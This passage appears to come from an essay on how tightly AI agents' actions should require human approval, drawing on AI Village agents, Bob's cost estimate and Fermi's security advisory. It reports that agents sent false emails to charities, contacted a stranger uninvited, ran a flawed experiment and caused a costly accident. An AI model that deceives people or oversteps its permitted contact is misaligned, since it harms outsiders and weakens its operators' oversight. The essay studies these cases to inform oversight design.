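Tight limits also slow the work, and Bob's figures allow a rough estimate of when they are worthwhile. Waiting for approval added about 110 minutes to a ten-minute job. The accident under full freedom took two days to repair, or about 16 working hours. Asking every time is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents a loss of that size at least once in about nine jobs (960 / 110 ≈ 8.7). The estimate treats an hour of the agent's waiting as equal to an hour of repair, and not every approval would take two hours. Still, it supports Bob's decision to stop asking about everything. A person who has to approve every file edit may also start approving requests without reading them, which removes the protection.

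The AI Village offers some evidence that agents can do useful work with little help. From July to September 2025, its staff stepped in mainly to set new goals, or when agents gave up or had serious technical problems. In that time the agents recruited their 39 participants and built their own websites. Binksmith also argues that the staff can't learn how well agents do real work, such as running a shop, without giving the agents access to the real world.

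But the agents did not do the experiment with 39 participants well, even with the staff's help, because it had no control group. The agents' freedom in the Village also led to the false emails to charities and the email to Pike. Tekofsky acknowledges that the staff could have foreseen these problems, although their severity was hard to predict. The agents' achievements are a better argument for letting them decide how they work than for letting them contact anyone they choose.

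Renze recommends starting with limits that seem too tight, measuring where they cause delays, and loosening them there. This is sensible for an operator's own files, because the operator both saves the time and loses the logs if something goes wrong. When an agent contacts strangers, the operator benefits but much of the burden falls on the strangers, so saving the operator time is a poor reason to skip approval.

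A complete ban on unsolicited contact would go too far, though. Fermi found insecure advice in the documentation of popular software libraries and filed a formal security advisory about one of them, axios. The maintainer responded, and a contributor volunteered to fix the problem. Software projects invite such reports, whereas Pike had not invited a thank-you note. But the Philadelphia police had also invited tips, so somebody should also check that what the agent reports is true. Fermi filed one such advisory in 90 runs, so its operator would have had only one to approve, if the operator was available.
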